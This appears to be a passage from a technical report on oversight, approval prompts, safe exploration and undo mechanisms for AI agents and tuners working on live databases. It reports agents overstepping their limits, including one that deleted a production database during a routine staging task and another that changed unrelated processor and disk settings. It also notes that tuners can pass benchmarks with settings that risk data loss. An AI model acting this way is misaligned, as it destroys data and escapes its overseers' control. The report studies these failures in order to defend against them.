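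Uncertainty about either should also move an action to a higher tier. The monitor that Hossain and colleagues built classifies each action as allowed, a violation or unknown. In the setup they tested, it blocks unknown actions as well as violations, so an action can't go ahead when evidence is missing.

Here is how a data team might apply these criteria to five actions:

| Action | Can the team reverse it? | Reach | Main uncertainty | Approval |
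|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add an index | Yes, by removing it | One table, where writes become slower | Whether building it will block writes | None below a size limit; weekly review |
| Raise the connection limit | Yes, perhaps with a restart | Every application on the server | Whether memory will run out at peak times | None within a tested range; otherwise one engineer |
| Fill in missing values | Only if the agent kept a record of which values it filled | Every report and model that uses the column | What a missing value means | Someone who knows the data |
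| Delete a column | Only from a backup | Every query that uses it, including other teams' | Whether a rarely run job still needs it | The data's owner, after a check for dependent jobs |
| Delete a volume | Often not | The whole database, perhaps with its backups | Whether it belongs to production | Two people, or no access for the agent |

How much review an action needs depends on the circumstances as well as the command. Adding an index to a huge table at midday can stall an entire application, so it needs an engineer's approval. Deleting a temporary test volume may not need approval if the cloud provider's records confirm that the volume is temporary. A system that sorted actions by the agent's guess would have made the same mistake as PocketOS's agent.

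The team also has to decide what happens when the agent gets stuck. Claude Code's automatic mode stops and asks the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. If no user is present, it ends the session. A data team could send blocked actions to the data's owner for approval, then to the on-call engineer, and treat no reply as a refusal. It might approve a few emergency actions in advance, such as adding storage before a disk fills up.

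Somebody must write the rules, and people seem reluctant to commit themselves. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. One group approved actions one at a time, another left the review to a model, and a third set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

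The group with rules blocked the least, 20.1 percentage points less than the group that approved every action. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them later. They approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went through. The result suggests that a policy does little unless somebody is prepared to choose "never", though database engineers might write stricter rules.

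### What an approval request should show

Most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). Hossain and colleagues explain why that isn't enough with an example in which a user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know where the contents came from.

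They tested four kinds of prompt on 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 for each kind. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
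| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Volunteers approved fewer unsafe requests when they saw more information. The benefit of stating the consequence is less certain, because the adjusted difference from the full log was 7.9 points, with a plausible range that included zero. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, the last two designs did equally badly, with seven unsafe approvals out of 30. The volunteers also knew their job was to judge requests, and half the requests they saw were unsafe. Anthropic's testers, who met a single dangerous command among many routine ones, did far worse.

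A good request for a database change would therefore quote the user's original limits, give the exact command and target, state the combined effect and link to the evidence. *Let the Agent Do It?* adds that the request should show whether the action is recoverable. At PocketOS, such a request would have shown that a staging task was about to delete the production database and its ordinary backups. As with sorting, these facts have to come from the cloud provider's records, not from the agent.

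### Is it safer to leave people out?

There is a good case that fast, routine work doesn't need a person to check each action. Bainbridge accepted part of this case herself. She wrote that if a plant can fail within seconds, it needs a reliable automatic response whatever the cost, and that if this is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. Nobody at Facebook needed to approve turning a switch port off and on again. In Anthropic's experiment, testers caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier let through, which suggests that a tired person adds very little to a good filter.

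Real sessions offer some support. Anthropic used a model to grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in automatic mode contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. However, users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

The case is much weaker when mistakes are serious. Software that makes a wrong judgement can repeat it wherever it runs, as AWS recognised when it switched off its DNS automation worldwide. People differ in how they respond, and *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that this variability is indispensable and that safety engineers too often try to eliminate it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

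People who oppose removing human supervision usually argue that supervisors should move to slower decisions, where they have time to think. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its requests to take individual actions. Some of those rejections are probably matters of taste, but people do seem to read plans. Approving a plan is only useful if the agent must ask again before departing from it, since PocketOS's agent decided on the deletion partway through a routine task. GitHub divided the work in a similar way when it limited failover between regions.

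People who make only the slow decisions will lose the practice they need to make them well. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period each shift, or train on a simulator. She thought the most successful automation might need the greatest investment in training, because operators rarely have to step in. A data team could have engineers resolve one incident a week without the agent and regularly rehearse restoring a database, though this would take some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

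## How can a system try out changes on a live database safely?

An experienced engineer can judge from a plan whether deleting a column is wise, but the only way to learn whether a database will run faster with 12 GB of memory for its cache or with 13 GB is to try both and measure. A self-tuning database may run such trials every few minutes, which is too often for a person to approve each one. When a trial goes badly, users wait longer or get errors. Safe exploration means trying new actions to learn from them without letting performance or data safety fall below a set limit.

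### Why a self-tuning database has to experiment

Database settings affect one another, and their best values depend on the queries being run. No known method can calculate the best combination efficiently, so tuning software tries some configurations, measures their performance and uses the results to choose the next ones.

In *Towards Dynamic and Safe Configuration Tuning for Cloud Databases*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2022) ran two earlier tuners on a MySQL database. Between 50% and 70% of the configurations that the tuners suggested were worse than the default, and the tuning hung the system twice by assigning more memory than the machine had. The tuners were OtterTune, which builds a statistical model of performance, and CDBTune, which learns by trial and error. The workload was TPC-C, a standard benchmark that imitates a wholesaler's order processing.

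The designers of these tuners meant them to run on a copy of the database, where a bad trial takes time but does no other harm, and helps the tuner learn which settings to avoid. But a good result from a copy may not last. When the researchers took the best configurations from this test and gradually changed the mix of transactions, performance fell below the default after 75 minutes. A tuner that stops experimenting can therefore do harm by keeping settings that used to be good.

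### How OnlineTune limits its experiments

Zhang and colleagues, who worked at Peking University and Alibaba, built OnlineTune to tune a live database directly. They define its task as

maximise f(θ, c) over θ, subject to f(θ, c) ≥ τ

Here θ is a configuration, which gives one value for every knob. The context c describes what the tuner can't control, such as the number of queries per second, the kinds of query, and how many rows they must examine. The function f gives the resulting performance, and τ is the lowest performance the operator will accept. OnlineTune normally sets τ to the default configuration's performance under the same workload.

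The difficulty is that nobody knows f(θ, c) until the database has run with θ. OnlineTune estimates it with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a predicted mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each untried configuration:

μ = kᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹y

σ² = k₀ − kᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹k

The list y holds past measurements. K contains the similarities between past trials, k contains the candidate's similarity to each of them, and I is the identity matrix. The number s² accounts for measurement noise, and k₀ is the model's uncertainty before any trials. Similarity depends on both the configuration and the context, so a result from a busy afternoon counts more on another busy afternoon than on a quiet night.

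The model's predictions are more uncertain for configurations unlike those already tried. Suppose that before any trials it predicts 1,000 transactions a second, with a standard deviation of 200, and that one trial, measured without noise, then gives 1,200. For a candidate with a correlation of 0.95 to that trial, the prediction becomes 1,190 with a standard deviation of 62. For a candidate with a correlation of 0.5, it becomes 1,100 with a standard deviation of 173.

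OnlineTune treats a candidate as safe only if the lower bound μ − βσ is above τ. A larger β makes the test more cautious. In the table, τ is 1,000 transactions a second and β is 2.

| Candidate | μ | σ | Lower bound, μ − 2σ | Upper bound, μ + 2σ | Safe to try? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,150 | 50 | 1,050 | 1,250 | Yes |
| B | 1,400 | 250 | 900 | 1,900 | No |
| C | 1,080 | 30 | 1,020 | 1,140 | Yes |

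B has the highest predicted performance, but it doesn't count as safe because the prediction is so uncertain. OnlineTune usually picks the safe candidate with the highest upper bound, which here is A. Occasionally it picks a very uncertain candidate at the edge of the safe set, because the result may show that more configurations are safe. If later trials near B reduce its σ to 150 and leave its mean unchanged, its lower bound rises to 1,100 and OnlineTune can try it.

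Even a perfect model would allow some mistakes. With β = 2 and normally distributed errors, a candidate that only just passes has a 2.3% chance of falling short. At one trial every three minutes, or 480 a day, that could mean 11 shortfalls a day. OnlineTune takes β from a published formula. An operator could raise β to reduce shortfalls, but the tuner would then reject more good configurations.

The method also needs at least one configuration that the operator already knows to be safe. OnlineTune starts from the default and searches only a region around the best configuration found so far, because 40 knobs with ten values each give 10⁴⁰ combinations, and a Gaussian process predicts poorly with more than about ten knobs. The region first extends 5% of each knob's range from that configuration. Its radius doubles after a run of improvements and halves after a run of failures. For a memory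 setting that runs from 0 to 16 GB, the radius starts at 0.8 GB and reaches 3.2 GB after two doublings.

Searching only a small region can trap the tuner near a mediocre configuration. If OnlineTune runs out of safe candidates or keeps failing to improve, it instead searches along a straight line through the best configuration. The line may run in a random direction or vary only one important knob. This lets the tuner search further away without considering every combination.

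Expert rules then remove some candidates that the statistical model would accept. The rules come from MysqlTuner, an existing tool. One keeps the total size of the memory buffers below the machine's physical memory. Another covers a knob that limits how many threads can work inside the database at once. A value of 1 allows a single thread, but 0 means no limit. The Gaussian process predicts similar results for neighbouring values, so without the rule the system would probably try 1 after getting good results with 0.

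Some rules are too strict for a particular workload. When a rule has blocked the model's choice several times, OnlineTune ignores that one rule and tries the configuration. If enough of these trials are safe, it relaxes the rule, for example by widening the permitted range. Operators can require more evidence before OnlineTune relaxes a rule they trust. They should probably never let it relax a rule that guards against running out of memory, because a setting can perform well for three quiet minutes and still crash the database at the next peak.

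### What happened in the tests

Zhang and colleagues tested OnlineTune on a cloud machine with eight virtual processors and 16 GB of memory. OnlineTune adjusted 40 MySQL settings, all of which can be changed without a restart, and ran each configuration for three minutes. The workloads were TPC-C, a Twitter-like web application, and JOB, a set of 113 analytical queries with many joins. They varied the mix of queries throughout, and the TPC-C database grew from 18 GB to 48 GB during tuning.

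In 400 trials, which took 20 hours, between 22.2% and 97.8% of the earlier tuners' suggestions fell below the limit. OnlineTune made 91.0% to 99.5% fewer unsafe suggestions, a reduction that would cut 200 unsafe trials to between one and 18, and it caused no system failures. Over the whole period, it also performed 16.2% to 21.9% better than settings chosen by experienced administrators, so it didn't stay safe just by leaving the settings alone.

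OnlineTune's safety measures sometimes slowed it down. On a steady TPC-C workload, it needed 176 trials to get within 10% of the estimated best configuration, while an ordinary tuner of the same statistical type needed 74. On the Twitter workload, OnlineTune was faster, needing 129 trials compared with 158. When the researchers removed parts of the design, they found that the statistical check prevented far more unsafe suggestions than the expert rules did, because the rules covered only a small share of the bad configurations.

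OnlineTune still suggested some unsafe configurations. On a six-hour recording from a real monitoring service, performance under several early configurations fell below the limit, though by less than 10%. There were more unsafe suggestions when the researchers switched abruptly from TPC-C to JOB. OnlineTune adapted faster the second time it ran JOB because it had kept its earlier observations of that workload. These are good results, but they come from the system's own developers, and six hours is a small sample of real use.

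### Why the lower bound is not a guarantee

The lower bound is only as reliable as the model that produces it. SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, uses a similar bound but comes with a mathematical proof. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) describes the aim as avoiding all violations with a probability that the user chooses. *PACSBO* (2024) explains that, at each step, SafeOpt tries the most uncertain configuration among those that might be the best and those that might enlarge the safe set.

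The proof requires the user to supply an upper bound on the function's "RKHS norm", which measures roughly how sharply performance can change between similar configurations. If the bound is correct, a few good measurements are enough to rule out a sudden drop nearby. The proof no longer applies if the real function is rougher than the bound allows.

Engineers rarely know this number. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) argues that they can't at present derive it from what they normally know about a system, and that nobody can therefore ensure that such methods are safe in practice. According to *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), setting the number too low can easily lead to safety violations, while setting it too high can leave the algorithm with nothing it is allowed to try. PACSBO and *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert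 spaces* (2025) estimate the number from data instead, but their guarantees depend on other assumptions.

Databases are a hard case because their performance can drop suddenly. Enlarging a memory buffer may help steadily up to 13 GB and then exhaust the machine's memory at 16 GB. After good results at 11, 12 and 13 GB, a model that assumes performance changes smoothly would rate the next increase as more likely to be safe. OnlineTune relies on its expert rules to catch such cases, and it doesn't claim a proof that every trial is safe.

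The threshold can also be wrong. In one test, Zhang and colleagues started from MySQL's default settings, which reserve 128 MB for the main buffer, instead of the administrators' settings, which reserve 13 GB. OnlineTune stayed above the threshold, but that threshold was now the performance of a badly configured database. Much of the performance that passed would be a serious slowdown for a company that relied on the administrators' settings.

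A threshold on the wrong measure has a similar effect. *TuxBot* (Liargkovas, Franke and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a conventional tuner called MLOS adjusted the operating system under Memcached, a program that keeps frequently used data in memory. At one point Memcached was handling 498,136 requests a second, close to the 499,995 in its stable state, but the slowest 1% of requests took at least 15 milliseconds, up from 1.4. A rule requiring at least 95% of normal throughput would have allowed this configuration despite the delays.

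The workload can change after the tuner makes its prediction. OnlineTune examines the queries at the start of each interval and assumes that they will stay much the same until the end. If a ticket sale opens a minute later, the database has to handle the surge with settings chosen for light traffic. Shorter intervals would let the tuner react sooner, but in a test with five-second intervals it made more unsafe suggestions, because performance varied so much between measurements even with the same settings.

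### Testing on a copy or a branch

A team that tests on a copy first can try changes that OnlineTune doesn't attempt, such as changes that restart the database or alter its tables, without exposing users to any failures.

To tune a copy, the customer has to pay for a separate test environment and replay recorded queries on it. Zhang and colleagues give the expense and delay as reasons for tuning the live database, but they also suggest combining the approaches. The tuner could explore widely on a copy, then try the most promising configurations on the live system and continue cautiously from there.

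A database branch is a copy that shares the original's stored data and stores separately only what changes in either one afterwards. A branch of a 500 GB database can therefore be ready quickly and take up little extra space at first. This makes it practical to give an agent a new branch for each attempt and discard the ones that fail.

Suppose an agent has to split a column of customer names into first and last names. On a branch, its script fails on 300 customers who have only one name, and the agent corrects the script. The team can't replace the live database with the branch, because the branch lacks the orders customers have placed since it was created. To merge the change, the team runs the corrected script on the live data. The script may still fail if a customer has registered with a blank name in the meantime, so it needs to check its own result and stop if something is wrong.

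The branch also has no real users, so a change that locks a table for four seconds is harmless there. On the live database, every checkout that needs the table has to wait. If a long report is already reading the table, the change may wait for the report while new requests queue behind the change. A fresh branch may also run slowly because its memory doesn't yet hold frequently used data, so it is a poor place to compare small differences in speed.

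Branches work best for finding errors in scripts and checking what a change does to the data. For settings whose effect depends on traffic, a branch can rule out configurations that crash, but the team still has to measure the rest under live conditions.

### Applying a change and measuring the result

Microsoft's Azure SQL Database can automatically create and remove indexes on the live system, and it reverses changes that don't help. *Automatically Indexing Millions of Databases in Microsoft Azure SQL Database* (Das, Grbic and colleagues, 2019) describes this service, which customers had already been using for more than two years.

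Tools that recommend indexes usually use the query optimiser, the part of a database that plans how to run each query, to estimate how much work a query would take if a certain index existed. Microsoft researchers including Chaudhuri warn that these estimates can be wrong enough for a recommended index to make queries much slower. Machine-learning models can reduce the risk, but they work less well on databases unlike the ones in their training data.

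After Azure creates or removes an index, it monitors performance and reverses the change if the expected improvement doesn't appear, according to SQLServerCentral's *Azure SQL Database*. About 11% of the indexes that the service created automatically made queries slower until it removed them. That figure doesn't include any harm the service failed to detect.

According to *Automatic Index Management in Azure SQL Database* (2018), Azure checks the result of a recommended index if the customer presses the "Apply" button in the web portal, but not if the customer creates the same index by hand.

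Indexes suit this method because they hold no original data. The service can delete a new index without losing records and can rebuild one it shouldn't have removed, though a large index takes time to build. A repair in which an agent changes several systems in turn is much harder to reverse.

The measurement also has to account for changes in workload. If Azure added an index on a Friday evening and queries ran 30% faster on Saturday, the reason might be that fewer people were using the database. Comparing the same queries under similar conditions helps, but some queries run too rarely to compare this way. An index that looks useless for three weeks may be essential to a report that runs at the end of the month. According to Microsoft's *Automatic tuning in Azure SQL Database and Azure SQL Managed Instance*, Azure keeps the history of automatic changes for 21 days unless the customer exports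 it, so an engineer investigating a slow monthly report may find that the relevant entry is gone.

Reversing a setting doesn't always reverse its effects. Liargkovas and colleagues found that on Memcached and the search program Xapian, conventional tuners created queues so long that the service didn't recover within the session. AWS had the same problem in October 2025, when its server-management software stayed overloaded after DynamoDB came back. Operators who plan to rely on reversal should test that performance recovers, and may also have to reduce incoming traffic.

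### How the language-model tuners of 2026 check their proposals

Language models give tuners some knowledge of what each setting means, which OnlineTune lacks. Three recent systems use this knowledge in different ways. *AgenticDB* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2027, available ahead of its journal date) describes an agent that looks for the current bottleneck and changes the relevant settings. TuxBot adjusts Linux beneath a running service, such as a PostgreSQL database, but doesn't change the database's own settings. *Why Database Manuals Are Not Enough* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes SysInsight, which analyses MySQL's source code to find out what each setting controls.

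| System | Settings | Check on a proposal | Response to a bad result | Evidence on safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgenticDB | MySQL or PostgreSQL knobs, then Linux settings | Fixed rules on names, ranges, hardware limits and known conflicts | Repairs the fault or restores the last safe configuration | Three example cases; no failure rate |
| TuxBot | Up to 41 Linux settings | Accepts only listed settings and permitted values; no command line | The model chooses a correction at a later step; original settings return when the session ends | Worse than default in 16.9% of measurement windows, against 28.8% for MLOS, excluding catastrophic runs |
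| SysInsight | 44 MySQL knobs | Gives the model tuning rules with confidence scores | Lowers the scores of the rules it followed | One worse-than-default configuration on each of two benchmarks, in sessions of 20 trials |

AgenticDB's checks don't use a language model, so a convincing explanation from the model can't get an invented setting past them. The model once proposed a Linux setting that the machine didn't support, and the checker rejected it. The checker also rejected the model's proposal to relax the rules that keep simultaneous transactions from seeing one another's changes. MySQL supports that option, but it would have changed what the benchmark measured.

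In the third case, the model proposed a PostgreSQL logging level that is incompatible with sending data to standby copies, and the database failed to restart. AgenticDB read the error log, restored a compatible level and got PostgreSQL running again. But Yang and colleagues cite this conflict in their introduction as one that PostgreSQL's documentation describes, so a checker with a list of known conflicts should have caught it. The agent also restarts the database for some changes and runs a benchmark after each one, so in this form it suits a copy of the database better than a live service.

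TuxBot's developers had good reason not to give its model a command line. In an earlier experiment, an agent with command-line access switched off processors and changed disk settings that had little to do with its task. TuxBot's model can only fill in values for an approved list of settings. However, MLOS used the same interface in the main tests and still caused the catastrophic slowdowns on Memcached and Xapian. The interface blocks forbidden settings, but it doesn't block permitted combinations that perform badly. TuxBot avoided those slowdowns because its model made better choices, but the design doesn't guarantee that it always will.

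A rate of 16.9% means that about five of the 30 five-second windows in a tuning session were worse than the default. That may be acceptable for a service that can tolerate brief slowdowns. The rate is not directly comparable with OnlineTune's results because the systems tuned different things and used different intervals. A tuner that crashes mid-session can't restore the original settings, so a live service needs a fallback outside the tuner.

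SysInsight's rules are more specific than the advice in most manuals. One rule recommends enlarging the main buffer by 16% to 50% of the machine's memory when the function that looks for free memory pages takes more than 16% of running time. The rule has a confidence of 0.87, which means the adjustment improved performance in 87% of past trials under those conditions. If that score came from 100 trials, one more failure would lower it to 87/101, or 0.86.

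These rules go into the model's prompt along with untested ideas. The model may depart from the rules, so they are only guidance, like the written instructions at PocketOS. SysInsight has no equivalent of OnlineTune's test against τ. SysInsight's experiments also started from MySQL's default settings, which are easy to improve on. Its developers acknowledge that the gains would be smaller on a database already tuned for production.

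Combining these methods looks promising because each would catch some errors that the others miss. A language model could propose a configuration, fixed rules could reject impossible values, and a statistical model could reject candidates whose lower bound is too low. None of these three papers tests the full combination on a live production database.

### Fast settings that can lose data

All the limits so far concern speed, but some of the fastest settings are fast because they protect data less well. MySQL's innodb_flush_log_at_trx_commit setting controls when the database saves its record of completed transactions to disk. At the default value of 1, MySQL saves the record before it confirms each transaction. At 0 or 2, it normally saves about once a second. This can make a busy database much faster, but a power cut may erase roughly the last second of confirmed transactions, which for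 a store taking 1,000 orders a second is about 1,000 orders that customers believe they have placed.

A tuner that maximises throughput would register only the improvement. Suppose the safe setting gives 1,050 transactions a second and the risky one gives 1,600. With τ at 1,000, both pass, and the tuner picks the risky one. More trials could correct this only if the power failed during one of them and the tuner counted the missing orders.

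AgenticDB's model can choose this setting when saving the log seems to be the bottleneck. The paper doesn't show whether the model lowered the protection in the tests, but the largest gains, up to 337.7% over the best competing tuner, were on workloads that mostly write data. The researchers studied speed, operating-system settings, failed configurations, and the choice of model and memory. They didn't set out to test whether confirmed data survives a crash.

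The PostgreSQL failure carried a similar risk. If the model had also switched off the connections to standby copies, the database could have restarted normally and perhaps run faster. The benchmark would then have recorded a success, even though the database could no longer keep a standby copy up to date.

Operators therefore need to specify how data must be protected, separately from the performance limit. They can fix the knobs that affect logging, replication and backups, and give the tuner an account that can't change them. For any other knob that might affect durability, they can cut the power to a test copy during heavy writing, restart it and compare its records with the list of transactions it had confirmed.

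## Can an agent's actions be undone?

A tuner that slows a database down can usually restore the old setting. But an agent that carries out a whole task may leave changes in several systems, some outside the company.

Suppose the online shop has an agent that pays its suppliers, and the agent receives an invoice for £2,400 from Northgate Paper. The agent adds a column for payment references to the invoices table, has the bank send the money, records the bank's reference in the new column, and emails a confirmation with the invoice attached. An accountant then notices that the agent used the bank account and email address of Northgate Packaging, a competitor of Northgate Paper. Northgate Packaging now has the £2,400 and a list of its rival's prices.

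### Three kinds of undo

The shop could restore the agent's own state (its conversation, plan and working files) to an earlier point. This would not change the invoices table or bring back the money. It could make things worse, because an agent restored to a point before the payment has no record of it and may send another £2,400 to the same wrong account.

The shop could also restore the data the agent changed. A database can cancel a transaction until it commits, which makes its changes permanent. After that, someone has to reverse the change or load an older copy. Removing the new column would also erase the bank's reference, which the accountant needs to trace the payment.

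Compensation is a new action that offsets an effect the shop can't roll back. The accountant can ask Northgate Packaging to return the money and delete the invoice.

| Agent's action | Effect of restoring the agent | Effect of restoring the data | Compensation | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a column to the invoices table | None | Removes the column | Not needed | Programs that already rely on the column |
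| Sends £2,400 | The agent may pay again | Erases the payment reference | Ask for the money back | Fees and delay, or the whole loss if the company refuses |
| Emails the invoice | The agent may send it again | None | Ask the company to delete it | The competitor knows the prices |

In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described a systematic way to use compensation, which they called a saga. Engineers divide a long task into steps T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ and write a compensating action Cᵢ for each step Tᵢ. If the task fails after step j, the system runs the compensating actions in reverse order, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁. For the invoice, that means correcting the email, then recovering the payment, then removing the column. This order keeps the payment reference available until the accountant has finished with it. But a saga isn't guaranteed to restore the earlier state of the world, and a compensating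 action can itself fail.

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes between rolling back an agent's internal state, a partly finished workflow and an external effect. It reviews 435 works related to agents that keep information from one task to the next. Only 27 offered any kind of rollback, and even fewer could reverse an external effect.

### STRATUS: keeping a repair only if it does no harm

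*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025), presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, describes a system that repairs cloud services and reverses its own failed repairs. It has four agents. The detection agent notices a failure and the diagnosis agent looks for the cause, but neither can change anything. The mitigation agent plans and carries out a repair, and the undo agent reverses the repair if it fails. A conventional program with fixed rules decides which agent runs next.

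The system follows a rule called transactional no-regression. Before a repair, it records the state of the service and calculates how badly the service is doing:

μ = w₁A + w₂V + w₃L

A is the number of active alerts, V is the number of broken service-level agreements (promises to customers about speed or availability), and L is the number of unhealthy machines. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive and set how much each problem counts. If the whole service is down, μ is infinite.

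Suppose an alert has a weight of 1, a broken agreement 3 and an unhealthy machine 5. A service with four alerts, two broken agreements and one unhealthy machine scores 4 + 6 + 5 = 15. If a repair leaves two alerts and the unhealthy machine, the score falls to 7 and STRATUS keeps the repair. If the repair leaves one alert, one broken agreement and three unhealthy machines, the score rises to 19 and STRATUS undoes the whole repair.

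STRATUS compares only the severity scores before and after an attempted repair. In one of the paper's examples, the agent moves work off a machine, which raises the severity from 12 to 18 before it falls to 9. A rule that stopped the agent as soon as the severity rose would have prevented this repair. In another example, the agent installs a faulty version of a program. The severity rises from 15 to 24 and then 30, so the undo agent restores the old version and the severity returns to 15.

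STRATUS reverses any repair that leaves the service with a higher severity than it had when the repair began, so the severity after each finished repair can't be higher than it was when STRATUS detected the failure. The proof covers only the states between repairs, though. Customers who used the service while the faulty program was running experienced the severity of 30.

The proof also rests on three assumptions:

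1. Only one agent changes the system at a time. STRATUS enforces this with a lock, but an engineer or a scaling program outside STRATUS could still change the same service during a repair.
2. Undo restores the earlier state exactly. STRATUS keeps a stack of the agent's changes and reverses them from the most recent to the oldest. It rejects actions that have no undo, or replaces them with ones that do. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.
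3. Each repair has a limited number of commands, which the researchers set at 20.

The second assumption is the hardest to meet. STRATUS works with Kubernetes, a platform that adjusts the real system to match engineers' description of the programs they want running. Restoring the old description is often enough to restore the service, but it doesn't bring back rows that a program deleted from a database in the meantime. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo remains difficult where applications hold their own state or interact with the outside world, and that their rules may not catch every destructive action.

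The severity score misses problems that nobody is monitoring. If an agent silenced a pipeline alert by dropping the rows from two stores that had stopped reporting, A would fall and STRATUS would keep the change. STRATUS also keeps changes that leave the score the same, so a useless repair can stay in place.

### Does undo help an agent repair things?

The researchers tested STRATUS on two sets of simulated cloud failures, using the 2024 model GPT-4o.

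| Test | Agent | Problems solved | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIOpsLab, 13 problems | STRATUS | 69.2% | 812 seconds | $0.88 |
| AIOpsLab, 13 problems | AOL-agent, the best competitor | 46.2% | 223 seconds | $0.21 |
| ITBench, 18 problems | STRATUS | 50.0% | 1,721 seconds | $6.11 |
| ITBench, 18 problems | ITB-agent, the benchmark's own | 9.2% | 252 seconds | Not stated |

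The ITBench result is less impressive than it looks. In eight of those problems, the simulated fault disappeared when STRATUS restarted the failing component. Restarts probably account for most of its nine successes, but they wouldn't fix a wrong setting or a broken disk.

A more useful test ran STRATUS on AIOpsLab with parts of its design removed. With a single attempt at each problem, it solved two of the 13. When it could retry, but only from wherever the last attempt had left the system, it solved three. With undo between attempts, it solved nine. Retrying without undo also took longer, averaging 1,222 seconds, which fits the researchers' explanation that each failed repair made the next one harder.

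Thirteen problems is a small sample, but the difference between solving three and solving nine is large enough to take seriously. It doesn't show that every agent needs undo, because AOL-agent solved six of the same problems without it. STRATUS relied heavily on retries, making at least one on more than 80% of the problems and at least five on more than 30%. A newer model that gets more repairs right the first time would need undo less, at least for solving problems.

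### Cordon: holding effects back

STRATUS has no way to reverse the payment to Northgate Packaging, so under its own rules it should refuse to make it. An agent bound by such rules is little use for paying suppliers. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets the agent prepare an irreversible action but delays it until the end of the task.

Cordon sits between an agent and its tools. When the agent changes a file, Cordon makes the change in a shadow copy, and the agent's later steps read that copy as if it were the real one. When the agent tries to send a message or call an outside service, Cordon holds the request in an outbox. It also records the lineage of each result. At the end, Cordon checks the whole task against the user's intent, the agent's authority and the company's policy. If the task passes, Cordon applies the changes and releases the requests; otherwise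 it discards both.

Before the payment or the email went out, the accountant could check that the company about to be paid was the one that had issued the invoice. Reviewing the whole task can also reveal problems that no single step shows. In the paper's main example, an agent reads a log containing a secret key, summarises the log and prepares to post the summary to a team chat. Each step is routine, but together they could leak the key.

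Cordon's developers wrote 45 risky tasks of this kind. An agent without protection completed the harmful action in all 45. Cordon stopped all 45 actions beforehand, while stand-ins for existing defences stopped 14, missed 26 and noticed five only after the damage. The developers built the tasks around the weaknesses Cordon addresses, so its perfect score is less surprising than it sounds.

Undoing changes that were still in the shadow copy took a median of 4.17 milliseconds across 15 trials, and the agent could continue correctly every time. Resetting the files with Git was also quick, but it left a median of 73 differences behind because Git ignores files it isn't tracking. A more thorough Git clean-up failed in three of the 15 trials because it didn't restore file permissions. These trials involved small sets of files, so they don't show how long it would take to discard changes to a large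 database.

Cordon's main drawback is the wait for human approval. When someone approved every risky task, the average task took 31.35 seconds, 22.7% longer than without Cordon. Excluding the approval wait, tasks were 24.6% to 27.9% faster with Cordon. Together, these figures imply a wait of about 12 seconds per task. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people usually took longer than that to judge a request, so the delay in real use would probably be longer too.

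Holding an action back also means the agent doesn't get its result. The supplier agent can't record the bank's reference while the payment is still in the outbox. The shop would have to split the task in two and accept that the payment is final before the second part begins. Cordon can't undo an effect once it has released it, but it keeps a record to help with compensation. It also labels each request with a unique key so that a crash during release doesn't cause it to send the same payment twice.

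### Planarian: snapshots that include a database

In *PLANARIAN*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a system that lets an agent's changes happen immediately but records how to reverse them. They designed it because restoring only the agent's side can leave a contradiction. For example, if an agent cleans a remote database and writes a report on what it changed, rolling back only the report leaves the database changes in place with no explanation.

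Planarian saves "statepoints", each containing a snapshot of the agent's isolated workspace, including its running programs, and a count of the calls the agent had made to outside services by then. To return to a statepoint, Planarian reverses the later outside calls, most recent first, and then restores the workspace. It leaves the agent's conversation intact and adds a notice about the rollback, so the agent can still learn from the failed attempt.

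An ordinary database has no undo for committed changes, so Planarian adds one to each command. In a single transaction, it saves the old values of the rows the command will change, runs the command, and records the rows the command affected. To undo the command, Planarian restores the old values and deletes any rows the command added. It rejects commands it can't make reversible.

Guo and colleagues replayed recorded agent sessions to measure how much Planarian slows the work. On nine system administration tasks, saving a snapshot after every step made the work 1% slower, compared with 20% for a method that copied everything each time. On 16 software configuration tasks, the figures were under 3% and 59%. On 50 tasks with a PostgreSQL database, Planarian made the work 3% slower, including the time to roll back both the workspace and the database. The slowdown is small because Planarian saves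 only what has changed since the last snapshot and does much of the saving while the agent waits for its language model.

The only outside services the prototype supports are databases. A bank payment would need a compensating action written specifically for it, and no such action could erase what a competitor had learned from an email.

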